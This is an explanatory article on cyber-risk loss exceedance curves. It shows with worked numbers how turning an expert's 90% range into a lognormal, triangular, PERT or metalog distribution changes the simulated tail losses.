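# How input distributions shape the tails of simulated loss curves

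## How an expert's range becomes a loss exceedance curve

A loss exceedance curve is a graph of the probability that a year's losses will exceed a given amount. Organisations use it to decide how much insurance to buy, how much money to hold in reserve and which safeguards are worth their price. An analyst can draw the curve from records when past losses are plentiful. Rare, large losses seldom leave enough records, so the analyst asks experts for ranges and turns each range into a probability distribution. The analyst then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values for the inputs and records the resulting losses over thousands of simulated years. Boise State University's *Terminology & Concepts*, a chapter of a textbook on cyber risk, traces the technique to the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann and their work on the Manhattan Project.

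Smith (2018), in *Announcing Loss Exceedance Charts in the FAIR-U Training App*, gives a simple example of how to read a loss exceedance curve. The horizontal axis shows the loss over a year, and the vertical axis shows the probability of losing more than that. A firm whose insurance covers incidents up to $3.5 million can see that it has a 52% chance of losing more than that amount in a year. At $4 million the probability falls to 40%, and the chart ends at $6.8 million. The right-hand end of the curve, the tail, shows the rare, large losses that matter most to anyone worried about ruin. The tail's height depends heavily on how the analyst turned the expert's range into a distribution, which the finished chart doesn't show.

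### Percentiles, means and severity

A probability distribution describes how likely different values of an uncertain quantity are. A loss has a 95% chance of staying below its 95th percentile. The *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, from the industry consortium The Open Group, gives the example of losses that stay below $1 million nine times out of ten. The 90th percentile is then $1 million, and the chance of exceeding it is one in ten. An exceedance curve contains the same information as a set of percentiles, but it gives the chance of exceeding each loss instead of the chance of staying below it.

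The median is the 50th percentile. The mean is the average of all outcomes, weighted by probability. For losses, the mean is usually above the median because a loss cannot fall below zero but can be very large. The US Government Accountability Office's *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* describes a similar effect in project budgets, where the greater probability of overruns pulls the mean above the 50% level.

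The mean loss can be far larger than the median. *Risk Quantification Prototype*, example code for a 2024 conference talk, simulates cybersecurity breaches whose cost has a 5th percentile of $1,850 and a 95th percentile of $44.25 million. The parameters it prints imply a median of about $286,000 per breach. Dividing its simulated yearly loss by its simulated number of events gives a mean of about $27.6 million, nearly a hundred times as much. A few very large breaches account for almost all of the difference, so an error in the tail directly affects the mean.

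Analysts usually split a yearly loss into frequency, which is how often loss events happen in a year, and severity, which is the size of the loss when an event happens. A yearly event probability is slightly different from a frequency. If a single event has a 10% yearly probability, there can be at most one event in a year. If events have an average frequency of 0.1 a year, there is also about a 0.5% chance of two or more in a year, under the usual Poisson model for counts of independent events.

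### Where the practice comes from

Much of the present practice in cybersecurity goes back to a book and a standard. In the book, *How to measure anything in cybersecurity risk*, Hubbard and Seiersen (2016) argued against the risk matrix, the coloured grid on which organisations score likelihood and impact as low, medium or high. Chapter 5 describes their basic method as "a one-for-one substitution of the components of a risk matrix". A probability replaces the likelihood score, and a 90% range in money replaces the impact score. A lognormal distribution, in which values are positive and their logarithms are normally distributed, then turns that range into simulated losses, and the exceedance curve replaces the grid.

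Mullins's *Inherent and Residual Risk Simulation* translates the book's downloadable model for the modelling program Analytica. Experts on the organisation's systems supply the likelihood and monetary impact of each event. The model draws one curve without safeguards and one with them, and the user compares both with a third curve that shows how much risk the organisation will tolerate. According to O'Reilly's *The Rapid Risk Audit*, the second edition of the book starts with a model that produces a single average loss and then introduces Monte Carlo simulation, and both need only an Excel spreadsheet.

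The method has spread beyond the book. *Your Board Deserves a Number*, a newsletter about a training workshop, describes five inputs, a lognormal distribution and 10,000 simulated scenarios. The security company Zscaler builds a similar method into a commercial product. Its *Quantifying Loss With Monte Carlo Simulation* describes 1,000 runs, each combining a random breach event with a random loss between a lower and an upper bound.

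Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method that breaks risk into factors such as how often attackers act, how often they succeed and what each success costs. The Open Group maintains its public standard. FAIR analysts describe each input with a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. They commonly use these numbers to define a PERT distribution, which is a smooth, bounded curve.

That habit comes from tools and training, not from The Open Group, which calls its model "agnostic" about which distribution is right. It suggests a uniform distribution where the analyst knows only the two ends of the range, and a lognormal where the loss may have a "fat tail". It does not require software makers to offer any particular distribution, so practice varies. The toolkit that accompanies Boise State University's textbook provides both PERT inputs and triangular ones, which are bounded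 and have straight sides. In *A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, Wang, Neil and Fenton examined a FAIR model that used only triangular inputs. They considered this a limitation because triangles may approximate long-tailed risks poorly.

### The simulation, step by step

A hypothetical organisation faces one kind of loss event, which has a 10% chance of happening in any year and happens at most once a year. An expert is 90% sure that the loss from such an event would be between $1 million and $100 million.

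The analyst first needs a range that reflects what the expert believes. With a 90% range, the expert is 90% sure that the true value lies between the two ends, which analysts usually read as the 5th and 95th percentiles. The Open Group recommends starting with absurdly wide values, narrowing them, and then testing the result with an imaginary bet taken from Hubbard. The expert chooses between winning $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range and winning $1,000 if a spinning wheel, nine-tenths black and one-tenth red, stops on black. An expert who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure and should widen the range until they have no preference, at which point it is a 90% range. The same bet at 95% tests each end separately. The bet alone cannot show whether experts' ranges contain the true value 90% of the time, which has to be checked against real outcomes.

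Next the analyst chooses a distribution for severity and fits it to the range. The two percentiles are enough to fit a lognormal. For a PERT or triangular distribution, the analyst also needs a most likely value and must decide whether the expert's upper figure is a maximum or a 95th percentile.

The computer can then take over. For 10,000 simulated years of the example, it works as follows:

1. Draw whether an event happens. The program picks a random number between 0 and 1 and counts anything below 0.10 as an event. About 9,000 of the years pass without one.
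2. Draw the severity of each event from the chosen distribution. If that distribution respects the expert's two percentiles, about 50 of the 1,000 or so losses fall below $1 million, about 900 fall inside the range and about 50 exceed $100 million.
3. Add up the losses of each year. The example has at most one. *Risk Quantification Prototype* draws a number of events from a Poisson distribution, draws a separate severity for each and sums them.
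4. Repeat for every year in the run. The number of repetitions is a matter of choice, and *Risk Quantification Prototype* uses 50,000.
5. Sort the yearly totals from largest to smallest. The hundredth largest of 10,000 marks roughly the 99th percentile of yearly loss, and the tenth largest marks roughly the 99.9th.
6. Plot, for each loss size, the share of simulated years with a larger total.

### From severity percentiles to yearly percentiles

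Because nine years in ten bring no loss at all, a percentile of the yearly loss corresponds to a lower percentile of severity. To exceed some amount x in a given year, the organisation must first suffer an event, and the event must then cost more than x. For any x of zero or more, therefore:

P(yearly loss > x) = 0.10 × P(severity > x)

The 99.9th percentile of yearly loss is the amount that the loss has a 0.1% chance of exceeding in a year. If the yearly probability of an event is 10%, an event that happens has a 0.1% / 10% = 1% chance of costing more than that amount, so the yearly 99.9th percentile is the 99th percentile of severity. In general, if p is the yearly event probability and Q is the yearly percentile written as a fraction, the matching severity percentile is 1 − (1 − Q)/p, provided Q is larger than 1 − p.

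| Yearly percentile | Chance of a larger loss in a year | Matching severity percentile | Loss, as far as the expert's range fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.5th | 9.5% | 5th | $1 million |
| 95th | 5% | 50th | between $1 million and $100 million |
| 99th | 1% | 90th | between $1 million and $100 million |
| 99.5th | 0.5% | 95th | $100 million |
| 99.9th | 0.1% | 99th | $100 million or more |
| 99.99th | 0.01% | 99.9th | $100 million or more |

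A given percentile of yearly loss corresponds to a higher percentile of severity when the event is more common. If the event had a yearly probability of 1%, the 99.9th percentile of yearly loss would be the 90th percentile of severity, which is inside the expert's range. At 50%, it would be the 99.8th. With a Poisson frequency, the formula is only approximate, because a few years contain several losses that add up.

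### What the range leaves open

The expert has put 5% of the probability below $1 million, 90% between $1 million and $100 million, and 5% above $100 million. This fixes two points on the yearly curve, a 9.5% chance of exceeding $1 million and a 0.5% chance, or one year in 200, of exceeding $100 million. The expert has not said how the top 5% of severity is spread, so the range does not determine the curve for rarer losses.

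The expert did not say how large losses in the worst 5% of events could be, so very different curves fit the range. Suppose that these events all cost between $100 million and $110 million. The yearly 99.9th percentile is then at most $110 million, and these events add no more than $0.55 million to the mean yearly loss. Suppose instead that a quarter of them, or 1.25% of all events, cost at least $10 billion. The yearly 99.9th percentile is then at least $10 billion, and the worst 5% adds at least $12.5 million to the yearly mean. Both cases agree with what the expert said. The second may be implausible for a particular organisation, but the analyst would need another reason to reject it, such as a limit on the organisation's assets or liabilities.

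An analyst could also ask for the 99th percentile of severity. This would fix one more point on the distribution, but the expert would have to judge the worst event in a hundred, and the spread beyond that point would still be undetermined. Simulating more years would not determine it either, because every extra draw comes from the same assumed distribution.

The choice of distribution determines how the simulation treats losses above the expert's upper figure of $100 million. A lognormal has no upper limit, and its formula and the expert's two figures together determine how likely those larger losses are. A bounded distribution stops at the maximum the analyst enters, but the FAIR material is ambiguous about whether that maximum should be an absolute limit. The Open Group tells analysts to set the maximum so that the outcome exceeds it no more than one time in 20, yet it also tells them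 to select a distribution "bounded by the accurate range". Boise State University's toolkit never simulates a value outside the range the user enters. If the maximum in such a tool is $100 million, no simulated annual loss exceeds it, even though the expert's figures imply a larger loss about once in 200 years.

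## Lognormal inputs

The expert's two figures don't specify how large losses are in the worst 5% of events. A lognormal distribution provides those values by assuming that the logarithm of the loss follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Mu is the mean of that bell curve, and sigma, the log-standard deviation, measures its spread. The analyst must calculate both from the ends of the expert's range.

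### From a 90% range to mu and sigma

In any normal distribution, 5% of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and another 5% lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below it. If L and U are the lower and upper ends of the expert's range, and ln is the natural logarithm, then:

ln L = mu − 1.645 × sigma

ln U = mu + 1.645 × sigma

Adding the two equations removes sigma, and subtracting the first from the second removes mu:

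mu = (ln L + ln U) / 2

sigma = (ln U − ln L) / 3.29

The divisor 3.29 is the width of the middle 90% of a normal curve in standard deviations, or twice 1.645. Varonis' *Practical Cyber Threat Cost Analysis*, a security company's guide to Hubbard's approach, calls this shortcut the "range rule". The divisor is 2.56 for an 80% range and 3.92 for a 95% range, so an analyst who divides an 80% range by 3.29 gets a sigma about 22% too small.

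Any two percentiles can replace the 5th and 95th. In *Bayesian Cybersecurity Loss Forecasting*, Lefler (2026) models ransomware at a financial technology firm from a median and a 90th percentile, which lie 1.282 standard deviations apart. *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (2009) uses the same link between sigma and two percentiles to bring expert opinion into operational loss models. In each case sigma depends only on the ratio of the two values, so a range of $1 million to $100 million has the same sigma as a range of $10 to $1,000.

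### The example as a lognormal

For the range of $1 million to $100 million, the formulas give a mu of 16.12 and a sigma of 4.605 / 3.29 = 1.40. The median is exp(mu), or $10 million. Any other percentile is exp(mu + z × sigma), where z is the number of standard deviations between that percentile and the middle of a normal curve. The 99th percentile (z = 2.326) is about $260 million. The 99.9th (z = 3.090) is about $756 million, and one event in 2,000 costs more than $1 billion.

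The mean is exp(mu + sigma²/2), or about $27 million, which is 2.7 times the median. Losses above $100 million account for about 40% of the mean.

An event has a 10% chance of happening in a year, so the mean yearly loss is about $2.7 million, and the 99.9th percentile of yearly loss equals the 99th percentile of severity, $260 million. A loss above $1 billion happens about once in 20,000 years.

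### Moving the upper bound

Experts often find the upper end of a range hard to judge, and $200 million might seem as reasonable as $100 million. The table shows the effect of that change, with the lower bound still at $1 million.

| Severity | Upper bound $100 million | Upper bound $200 million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | $1 million | $1 million | 1.00 |
| Median | $10 million | $14.1 million | 1.41 |
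| Mean | $26.6 million | $51.7 million | 1.94 |
| 95th percentile | $100 million | $200 million | 2.00 |
| 99th percentile | $260 million | $599 million | 2.31 |
| 99.9th percentile | $756 million | $2.05 billion | 2.71 |

The chance that an event costs more than $1 billion rises from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 240.

The error grows with the percentile because the logarithm of the loss is linear in z. The expert's two bounds fix the line, and values beyond the upper bound, U, are extrapolated from it. Raising U while the lower bound stays fixed steepens the line, so higher percentiles move further. Doubling U raises mu by half of ln 2 and sigma by ln 2 / 3.29, which multiplies each percentile by 2 to the power (1/2 + z/3.29). The loss doubles at the 95th percentile, but it is multiplied by about 2.7 at the 99.9th and 3.1 at the 99.99th.

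The lower bound also affects the tail. Suppose the expert keeps the upper bound at $100 million but reduces the lower bound from $1 million to $500,000. The 99.9th percentile then rises by about a third, from $756 million to $1.03 billion, even though the expert has changed their mind only about small losses.

Lefler set the 90th percentile at 2.5 times the median for direct costs and 3.5 times the median for later costs such as fines and lawsuits. Lefler calls these two assumptions the most consequential in the model and notes that the tail responds more to sigma than to the frequency of attacks.

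### Positive and skewed losses

The usual case for the lognormal begins with its shape, which allows only positive losses and lets them span several orders of magnitude. *Loss modelling from first principles* (Parodi, Thrumble and colleagues, 2024), an actuarial working party's report, traces the lognormal's appeal to the beginnings of risk theory.

Both properties suit losses, but many other distributions share them. The lognormal is also symmetric on a logarithmic scale, which gives it a particular kind of skew. In the example, a loss above $1 billion is as likely as a loss below $100,000, because the first is a hundred times the median and the second is a hundredth of it. An expert who gives a 90% range has not claimed that these losses are equally likely. Sigma also controls both the middle of the curve and the tail, so an analyst cannot lengthen the tail without widening the middle.

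### Products of many factors

A stronger argument for the lognormal is that a loss can be the product of several factors. The cost of a data breach, for example, might be the number of records stolen, times the share of customers who claim compensation, times the cost of each claim. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution, so the product tends towards a lognormal. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) states this as a theorem for independent positive factors that share one distribution and whose logarithms have a finite mean and variance. It also states that variations of this argument explain many of the lognormals found in nature and society.

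The theorem describes what happens as the number of factors grows without limit, but a real loss may have only a handful. Suppose a loss starts at $10 million and four independent factors each either double it or halve it with equal probability. The sigma of the result is 1.39, almost the same as in the example. The middle of the curve is also similar, with 87.5% of losses between $1 million and $100 million, compared with 90% for the lognormal. But the largest possible loss is $160 million, when all four factors double it, while the lognormal puts 1% of losses above $260 million.

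Frisch and Sornette (1997), in *Extreme deviations and applications*, worked out the far tail of a product with a fixed number of factors. For a broad class of factors, extreme products occur when all the factors are large and of similar size. The product's tail then depends on the tail of each factor's distribution, which the central limit argument leaves out. In a discussion of how objects break into fragments, they noted that the argument holds only very close to the peak of the distribution. If the factors have exponential or normal tails, the product's tail eventually falls faster than a lognormal's. It falls more slowly if a single factor has a power-law tail, in which the chance of exceeding a value falls as a fixed power of that value. A lognormal may therefore overstate or understate the largest losses, even when a product describes them well.

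The argument can also fail when the multiplication happens over time, as when a quantity grows by a random percentage each year. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* points out that a lower limit on the quantity is enough to turn the lognormal into a power law. Parodi and colleagues simulated a million such paths, each starting at 1, with and without a lower limit of 0.5. After 10 units of time, both versions were still lognormal. By 20 units, the version with the limit had begun to depart from a lognormal, and by 500 it matched a power law. *Analysis and application of multiplicative stochastic process with a sample-dependent lower bound* (2022) uses a similar process, with a separate lower limit for each path, to model data that look lognormal up to the middle sizes but have a fatter tail above them.

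Whether losses grow this way is less certain. Parodi and colleagues suggest that court awards may do so because judges use earlier awards as benchmarks and tend to raise them by a percentage, while very small claims are not worth bringing. They acknowledge that no full theory exists yet.

Their practical objection to the lognormal is how fast its tail falls. They divide the chance of exceeding twice a given loss by the chance of exceeding the loss itself. For a power law, this ratio is the same at every loss size. For the lognormal in the example, it falls from 62% at $10 million to 32% at $100 million and 15% at $1 billion. Over a limited range the change can be hard to see, and *Convergent multiplicative processes repelled from zero* warns that a lognormal can be mistaken for a power law there. The working party found that lognormals fitted its liability claims badly and recommended against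 using them for large losses. That evidence comes from insurers' portfolios of claims, so it weakens the general presumption in favour of the lognormal but does not settle which curve is right for one organisation.

### Two numbers and the expert's best guess

Finally, the lognormal is convenient because two figures from an expert define the whole distribution, though this is also true of other two-parameter families. A Weibull distribution, which is also positive and skewed, has a 99.9th percentile of about $257 million when fitted to the same $1 million and $100 million. A log-logistic distribution, which has a power-law tail, has one of about $2.2 billion when fitted to the same figures. The lognormal's is $756 million, and the expert's range gives no reason to prefer it to either of the others.

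An analyst who fits a lognormal to only two bounds also cannot choose the median, which is always the geometric mean of the bounds, the square root of L × U. An expert who gives a range of $1 million to $100 million may think that half of all events would cost more than $20 million, but the lognormal's median is $10 million.

*Risk Quantification Prototype* checks for this conflict by taking a third figure and reporting how far it lies from the median implied by the bounds. For cybersecurity breaches, the averaged estimate is $318,750, 11% above the implied median. The simulation uses only the bounds, so the check serves only as a warning.

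An analyst who wants to respect the expert's median has to give up one of the bounds. The choice matters a great deal:

| Expert's median | Keep $100 million: 5th percentile | Keep $100 million: 99.9th percentile | Keep $1 million: 95th percentile | Keep $1 million: 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $250,000 | $1.39 billion | $25 million | $103 million |
| $10 million | $1 million | $756 million | $100 million | $756 million |
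| $20 million | $4 million | $411 million | $400 million | $5.56 billion |

With a median of $20 million, the two fits differ more than thirteenfold at the 99.9th percentile. If an expert becomes more optimistic about typical events and lowers the median, but the analyst keeps the upper bound at $100 million, the simulated extreme losses increase. This happens because sigma grows with the distance between the median and the upper bound.

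A lognormal shifted by a constant can match all three figures. For a median of $20 million, however, the shift gives about 3% of events a negative loss, and one of the reasons for choosing a lognormal is that it allows only positive values.

The analyst also needs to know what kind of best guess the expert has given. *Risk Quantification Prototype* labels the median "most likely", but the most likely value of a distribution is its peak. Guidance from ecoinvent, an environmental database, gives the peak of a lognormal as exp(mu − sigma²), which is always below the median. In the running example the peak is $1.4 million, and only 8% of events cost less. For the prototype's breaches, which have a sigma of 3.06, the peak is about $24.

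Entering a mean as the median of a lognormal inflates the simulated losses. Lefler took IBM's average cost of a breach in financial services, $6.08 million, split it into direct and later costs, and entered the two parts as medians. Because a lognormal's mean is higher than its median, the published results imply an average of about $9 million per event, roughly 50% more than IBM's figure.

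## Triangular and PERT inputs

Unlike the lognormal, triangular and PERT distributions use an expert's most likely value as well as the range. In the running example, suppose the expert says the most likely loss is $10 million. If the analyst uses the ends of the range as the minimum and maximum, the triangular distribution has a mean of $37 million and the PERT distribution has a mean of $23.5 million.

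### The formulas

Let a be the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. The height of a triangular distribution rises in a straight line from zero at a to a peak at m, then falls in a straight line to zero at b. Its mean is the simple average of the three numbers:

mean = (a + m + b) / 3

The chance of exceeding a loss x is the area of the curve to the right of x. For any x between m and b, that area is a small triangle:

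P(loss > x) = (b − x)² / ((b − a)(b − m))

PERT replaces the straight sides with a smooth curve. It is a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves on a bounded interval, stretched to run from a to b. Its height at x is proportional to (x − a)^(v − 1) × (b − x)^(w − 1), where the shape parameters v and w come from the expert's three numbers:

v = 1 + 4(m − a) / (b − a)

w = 1 + 4(b − m) / (b − a)

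The curve peaks at m, and its mean is:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The most likely value therefore counts four times as much as either end. The 4 is a convention, and the expert's three estimates can't be used to determine the right weight. Modified PERT lets the user choose another weight, and the mean becomes (a + weight × m + b) / (weight + 2). Wolfram's mathematical software and the R function documented in *The (Modified) PERT Distribution* both use 4 by default. A weight of zero gives a uniform distribution, and larger weights concentrate the probability around m. In the example, a weight of 2 gives a mean of $30.3 million and a weight of 10 gives $16.8 million.

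In the example, v is 1.36 and w is 4.64. Close to the maximum b, the chance of exceeding x shrinks roughly as (b − x)^w under PERT, which here is (b − x)^4.64, but only as (b − x)^2 under the triangular distribution, so losses near the maximum are much rarer under PERT.

### From missile schedules to losses

PERT began as a way to manage schedules. *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (Malcolm, Roseboom et al., 1959) describes how the US Navy used it to measure progress on the Polaris missile programme. Planners gave an optimistic (a), most likely (m) and pessimistic (b) estimate of how long each activity would take. The classical formulas turned these into a mean of (a + 4m + b) / 6 and a standard deviation of (b − a) / 6, from which planners could estimate the project's completion time.

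Readers of the 1959 paper kept asking where these assumptions came from, and Clark (1962), a co-author, answered them in a letter, *The PERT Model for the Distribution of an Activity Time*. *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* listed the beta distribution itself, the formulas for the mean and standard deviation, and the imprecision of the estimates as possible sources of error. Critics cited in *Estimating the Mean and Variance of Subjective Distributions in PERT* objected that there was no prior reason for the distribution to be a beta. Half a century after PERT's debut, Trietsch and Baker (2011) wrote in *PERT 21* that project scheduling still had no system that combined validated distributions with simple inputs.

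The classical PERT formulas were designed to estimate a mean and a standard deviation for each activity in a schedule, but a loss simulation draws from the whole distribution, including the far tail. Kim (2023), in *Rethinking PERT-Beta Distribution*, points out that the project management literature contains several versions of the PERT distribution, so the name alone does not identify a single curve.

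### The range as absolute limits

An analyst can keep the expert's $1 million and $100 million as the 5th and 95th percentiles and fit wider bounds around them. But if the analyst enters them into a tool that expects a minimum and a maximum, they become absolute limits, perhaps without the analyst noticing.

With absolute limits, the triangular mean is $37 million and the PERT mean is $23.5 million, compared with about $27 million for the lognormal. The PERT and lognormal means are close only by coincidence. About 40% of the lognormal's mean comes from losses above $100 million, which PERT rules out.

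The yearly exceedance curves show the difference more clearly:

| Loss in a year exceeds | Lognormal | Triangular | PERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5.0% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| $25 million | 2.6% | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| $50 million | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| $75 million | 0.75% | 0.70% | 0.03% |
| $90 million | 0.58% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| $100 million | 0.50% | 0 | 0 |
| $260 million | 0.10% | 0 | 0 |

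The triangular curve is above the lognormal for losses up to about $74 million and below it for larger losses. PERT crosses the lognormal at about $39 million. An organisation that worries about losing $25 million would find the triangular the most alarming of the three. One that could survive losing $90 million but not $200 million would find it reassuring, because the triangular assigns zero probability to a $200 million loss.

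Part of the gap at moderate losses arises because $10 million is the median of the lognormal but the peak of the triangular and PERT distributions. Half of lognormal events cost more than that, compared with 91% of triangular events and 78% of PERT events. If the analyst instead uses the lognormal's peak of $1.4 million as the most likely value, the triangular mean falls only to $34 million, while the PERT mean falls to $17.8 million.

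### The range as percentiles

Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, give the equations for fitting a triangular distribution around two percentiles. If L and U are the 5th and 95th percentiles, the minimum a and maximum b must satisfy:

(L − a)² = 0.05 × (b − a)(m − a)

(b − U)² = 0.05 × (b − a)(b − m)

These have no simple solution, but a computer can find a and b by repeated approximation, and the same approach works for PERT. The results for the severity of an event, in millions of dollars, are:

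| Distribution | Minimum | Maximum | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0 | none | 26.6 | 100 | 260 | 756 |
| Triangular, absolute limits | 1 | 100 | 37.0 | 79 | 91 | 97 |
| PERT, absolute limits | 1 | 100 | 23.5 | 54 | 68 | 81 |
| Triangular, percentiles | −11.2 | 128.8 | 42.6 | 100 | 116 | 125 |
| PERT, percentiles | −3.5 | 198 | 39.1 | 100 | 129 | 156 |

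Treating the expert's bounds as absolute limits lowers the loss that one event in 20 exceeds from the expert's estimate of $100 million to $79 million under the triangular distribution and $54 million under PERT. Fitting wider bounds restores the $100 million but lengthens the tail only a little. The largest loss the refitted PERT can produce is $198 million, which 1.6% of events exceed under the lognormal.

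The wider bounds also make both minimums negative, so about 4% of simulated events would earn the organisation money. The analyst can fix the minimum at zero and match only the upper percentile, which puts the maximum at $127 million for the triangular and $201 million for PERT. The 5th percentile then rises from the expert's $1 million to $8 million for the triangular and $3.8 million for PERT. With the most likely value at $10 million, neither distribution can match both percentiles without allowing negative losses.

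RiskAMP, a spreadsheet simulation add-in, has one PERT function that takes a minimum and maximum and another that takes the 10th and 90th percentiles. If an analyst enters a 90% range (the 5th and 95th percentiles) in the second function, it treats those values as the 10th and 90th percentiles, which doubles the probability outside each end from 5% to 10%.

### How large the errors are

The curve may also be poor when the expert supplies the correct minimum, maximum and most likely value. In *Determining the Accuracy of the Triangular and PERT Distributions*, Khan, Bickel and Hammond (2023) compared the two distributions with others that had the same bounds and peak, and judged the resulting errors "significant". Their comparison excludes the expert's mistakes, so any remaining error arises because many different curves share the same three numbers, as the triangular and PERT do in the example.

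Keefer and Bodily had measured errors of this kind forty years earlier. They took 78 beta distributions of varied shapes, gave each method exact inputs, and compared the estimated mean and variance (the square of the standard deviation) with the true ones. The table gives the average size of the errors.

| Method | Error in mean | Error in variance |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular, true minimum and maximum | 95.5% | 1,040% |
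| Classical PERT formulas, true minimum and maximum | 41.7% | 549% |
| Triangular, 5th and 95th percentiles used as the limits | 0.27% | 54.2% |
| Triangular, wider bounds fitted around the 5th and 95th percentiles | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Two triangles joined at the median, fitted to the 5th and 95th percentiles | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| Weighted median and 5th and 95th percentiles | 0.02% | 0.46% |

The very large errors occur when the true maximum is far beyond almost all of the probability. In the most skewed distribution of the set, the maximum is 31 times the mean, and a triangle that extends to it gives a mean more than ten times too high. Keefer and Bodily found that a triangle with percentiles as its limits instead consistently understated the variance by more than half, because it left out the tails. An analyst who asks for a true maximum may therefore overstate ordinary losses, while one who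 enters a 95th percentile as the maximum removes the extreme losses.

These percentages do not apply directly to the example, because every distribution in the test had a maximum and the test measured means and variances, not the 99.9th percentile. The test does show that the treatment of the range can matter more than the choice between a triangle and a smooth curve.

### Asking for a median

Khan and colleagues also found that distributions defined by a median tend to fit better than those defined by the most likely value. A median has half the probability on each side, but the split around the most likely value depends on the curve. This is why the share of events above $10 million could be 91% under one curve and 78% under another.

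A median is also easier to check. An expert who gives $10 million should be indifferent between betting that the loss will be above that figure and betting that it will be below. The peak of a curve has no comparably simple bet. Keefer and Bodily cite the ease of such consistency checks as an advantage of the median. Their most accurate simple method weights the median at 0.63 and the 5th and 95th percentiles at 0.185 each. In the example, where the median is $10 million, this gives a mean of $25 million, about 6% below the lognormal's.

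Even a good estimate of the median does not determine the tail. Keefer and Bodily tested the same weights on lognormal distributions and found that the errors grew quickly with sigma. At a sigma of 1.4, the value used in the example, the method understated the variance by 70%. They advised against using three-point approximations for highly skewed distributions, even to estimate only the mean and variance.

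### Where bounded inputs work well

The main defence of PERT and triangular inputs is that experts can supply them easily, without having to understand a log-standard deviation. According to Vose Software's *Distributions used in modeling expert opinion*, PERT is popular because the expert provides only three values and the software finds the shape.

Bounded distributions also prevent impossible draws. Suppose an input is the share of customers affected by a breach, with a 90% range of 5% to 80%. A lognormal fitted to that range would put about 3% of its draws above 100%. A PERT with a maximum of 100% avoids this. The analyst could also impose a maximum on the lognormal, but the PERT already has one.

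The choice of curve matters much less when the range is narrow. Suppose repairing a system will probably take 35 hours, with a range of 20 to 60. Even with those ends as absolute limits, the triangular mean is 38.3 hours and the PERT mean is 36.7. A lognormal with 20 and 60 as its 5th and 95th percentiles has a mean of 36.6 hours. Its 99th percentile is 75 hours, compared with 57 for the triangular. That difference might affect a staffing plan, but it is small compared with the almost threefold gap in the running example.

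*A Step-Wise Approach to Elicit Triangular Distributions* (Greenberg, 2013), a NASA training presentation, uses the length of a morning commute as its example. A commute has no strict maximum, but someone who makes it every day has seen most of what can happen. *Choice of Probability Distributions for Activity Durations in Project Networks* also supports using simple distributions in scheduling. It simulated 3,264 project networks and found that, with fewer than 50 observations per activity, carefully selecting a distribution gained little over using a normal one. This result concerns a project's total duration, which usually combines many activities, so the shape of any single input matters less. A rare loss may come from one event, with no others to average out the effect of the input's shape.

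Cardoso's *PERT distribution leads to overconfidence in outcomes* simulates schedules in which a task cannot begin until several earlier tasks have finished, so its start depends on the slowest of them. Adding more earlier tasks widened the forecast with lognormal inputs but narrowed it with PERT inputs, because the slowest task was increasingly likely to be close to its maximum duration. Cardoso's employer, nPlan, sells an alternative method, but the narrowing follows from having a maximum. A maximum affects simulated losses in the same way. In the running example, the largest of 100 independent events has a median of about $92 million under the triangular with absolute limits and $314 million under the lognormal.

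The case for triangular and PERT inputs is strongest when the input has a known limit or a narrow range, such as hours of work, shares of a total or the number of records in a database. It is weak for the total cost of a rare event when the "maximum" is only a figure the expert thinks the cost is unlikely to exceed.

### The metalog

An analyst with a median and two percentiles can use the metalog, a flexible distribution, instead of forcing them into a lognormal or a triangle. Thomas Keelin developed it from earlier work with Brad Powley on curves that take percentiles directly as inputs. *Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions* (Hadlock and Bickel, 2017) presents a related system built on the same foundation.

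The metalog specifies the loss at each percentile. If y is the percentile written as a fraction, its three-term version is:

loss at y = c1 + c2 × ln(y / (1 − y)) + c3 × (y − 0.5) × ln(y / (1 − y))

The first term sets the median, the second the spread and the third the skew. Three percentiles from the expert give three linear equations, which determine c1, c2 and c3. An analyst with more percentiles can add more terms, so the curve can take many more shapes than a lognormal.

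This basic version has no bounds, and it fails for the example. If it is fitted to a 5th percentile of $1 million, a median of $10 million and a 95th percentile of $100 million, its losses decrease from roughly the 2nd percentile to the 17th. That is impossible, since a higher percentile can't have a lower loss.

Setting a minimum of zero solves the problem. The analyst applies the formula to the logarithm of the loss instead of the loss itself. To add a maximum, B, the analyst applies it to ln(loss / (B − loss)). Every version in the table matches all three of the expert's figures:

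| Maximum chosen by the analyst | 99th percentile of severity | 99.9th percentile of severity |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $169 million | $197 million |
| $1 billion | $300 million | $739 million |
| None | $364 million | $2.2 billion |

With no maximum, the metalog for these figures is identical to the log-logistic distribution, which has a power-law tail. With a maximum of $1 billion, its 99.9th percentile happens to be close to the lognormal's $756 million. The analyst still has to decide whether there is a maximum and what it is. In the example, removing a $200 million maximum more than doubles the 99.9th percentile of yearly loss, from $169 million to $364 million.

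## Heavy tails and infinite means

The curves that fit the expert's range differ mainly in how quickly the probability of larger losses falls above $100 million. Statisticians classify tails by how quickly they fall, and some fall so slowly that the distribution has no finite mean.

### Thin, heavy and power-law tails

Let P(X > x) be the chance that a loss X exceeds x. The definitions compare this chance with an exponential curve, c × exp(−λx), where c and λ are positive constants.

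| Tail | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | P(X > x) is zero above some maximum | Triangular, PERT |
| Thin | P(X > x) stays below some exponential curve | Normal, exponential |
| Heavy | P(X > x) does not stay below any exponential curve | Lognormal |
| Power-law | P(X > x) = L(x) / x^alpha, where L(x) is almost constant for large x | Pareto, log-logistic |

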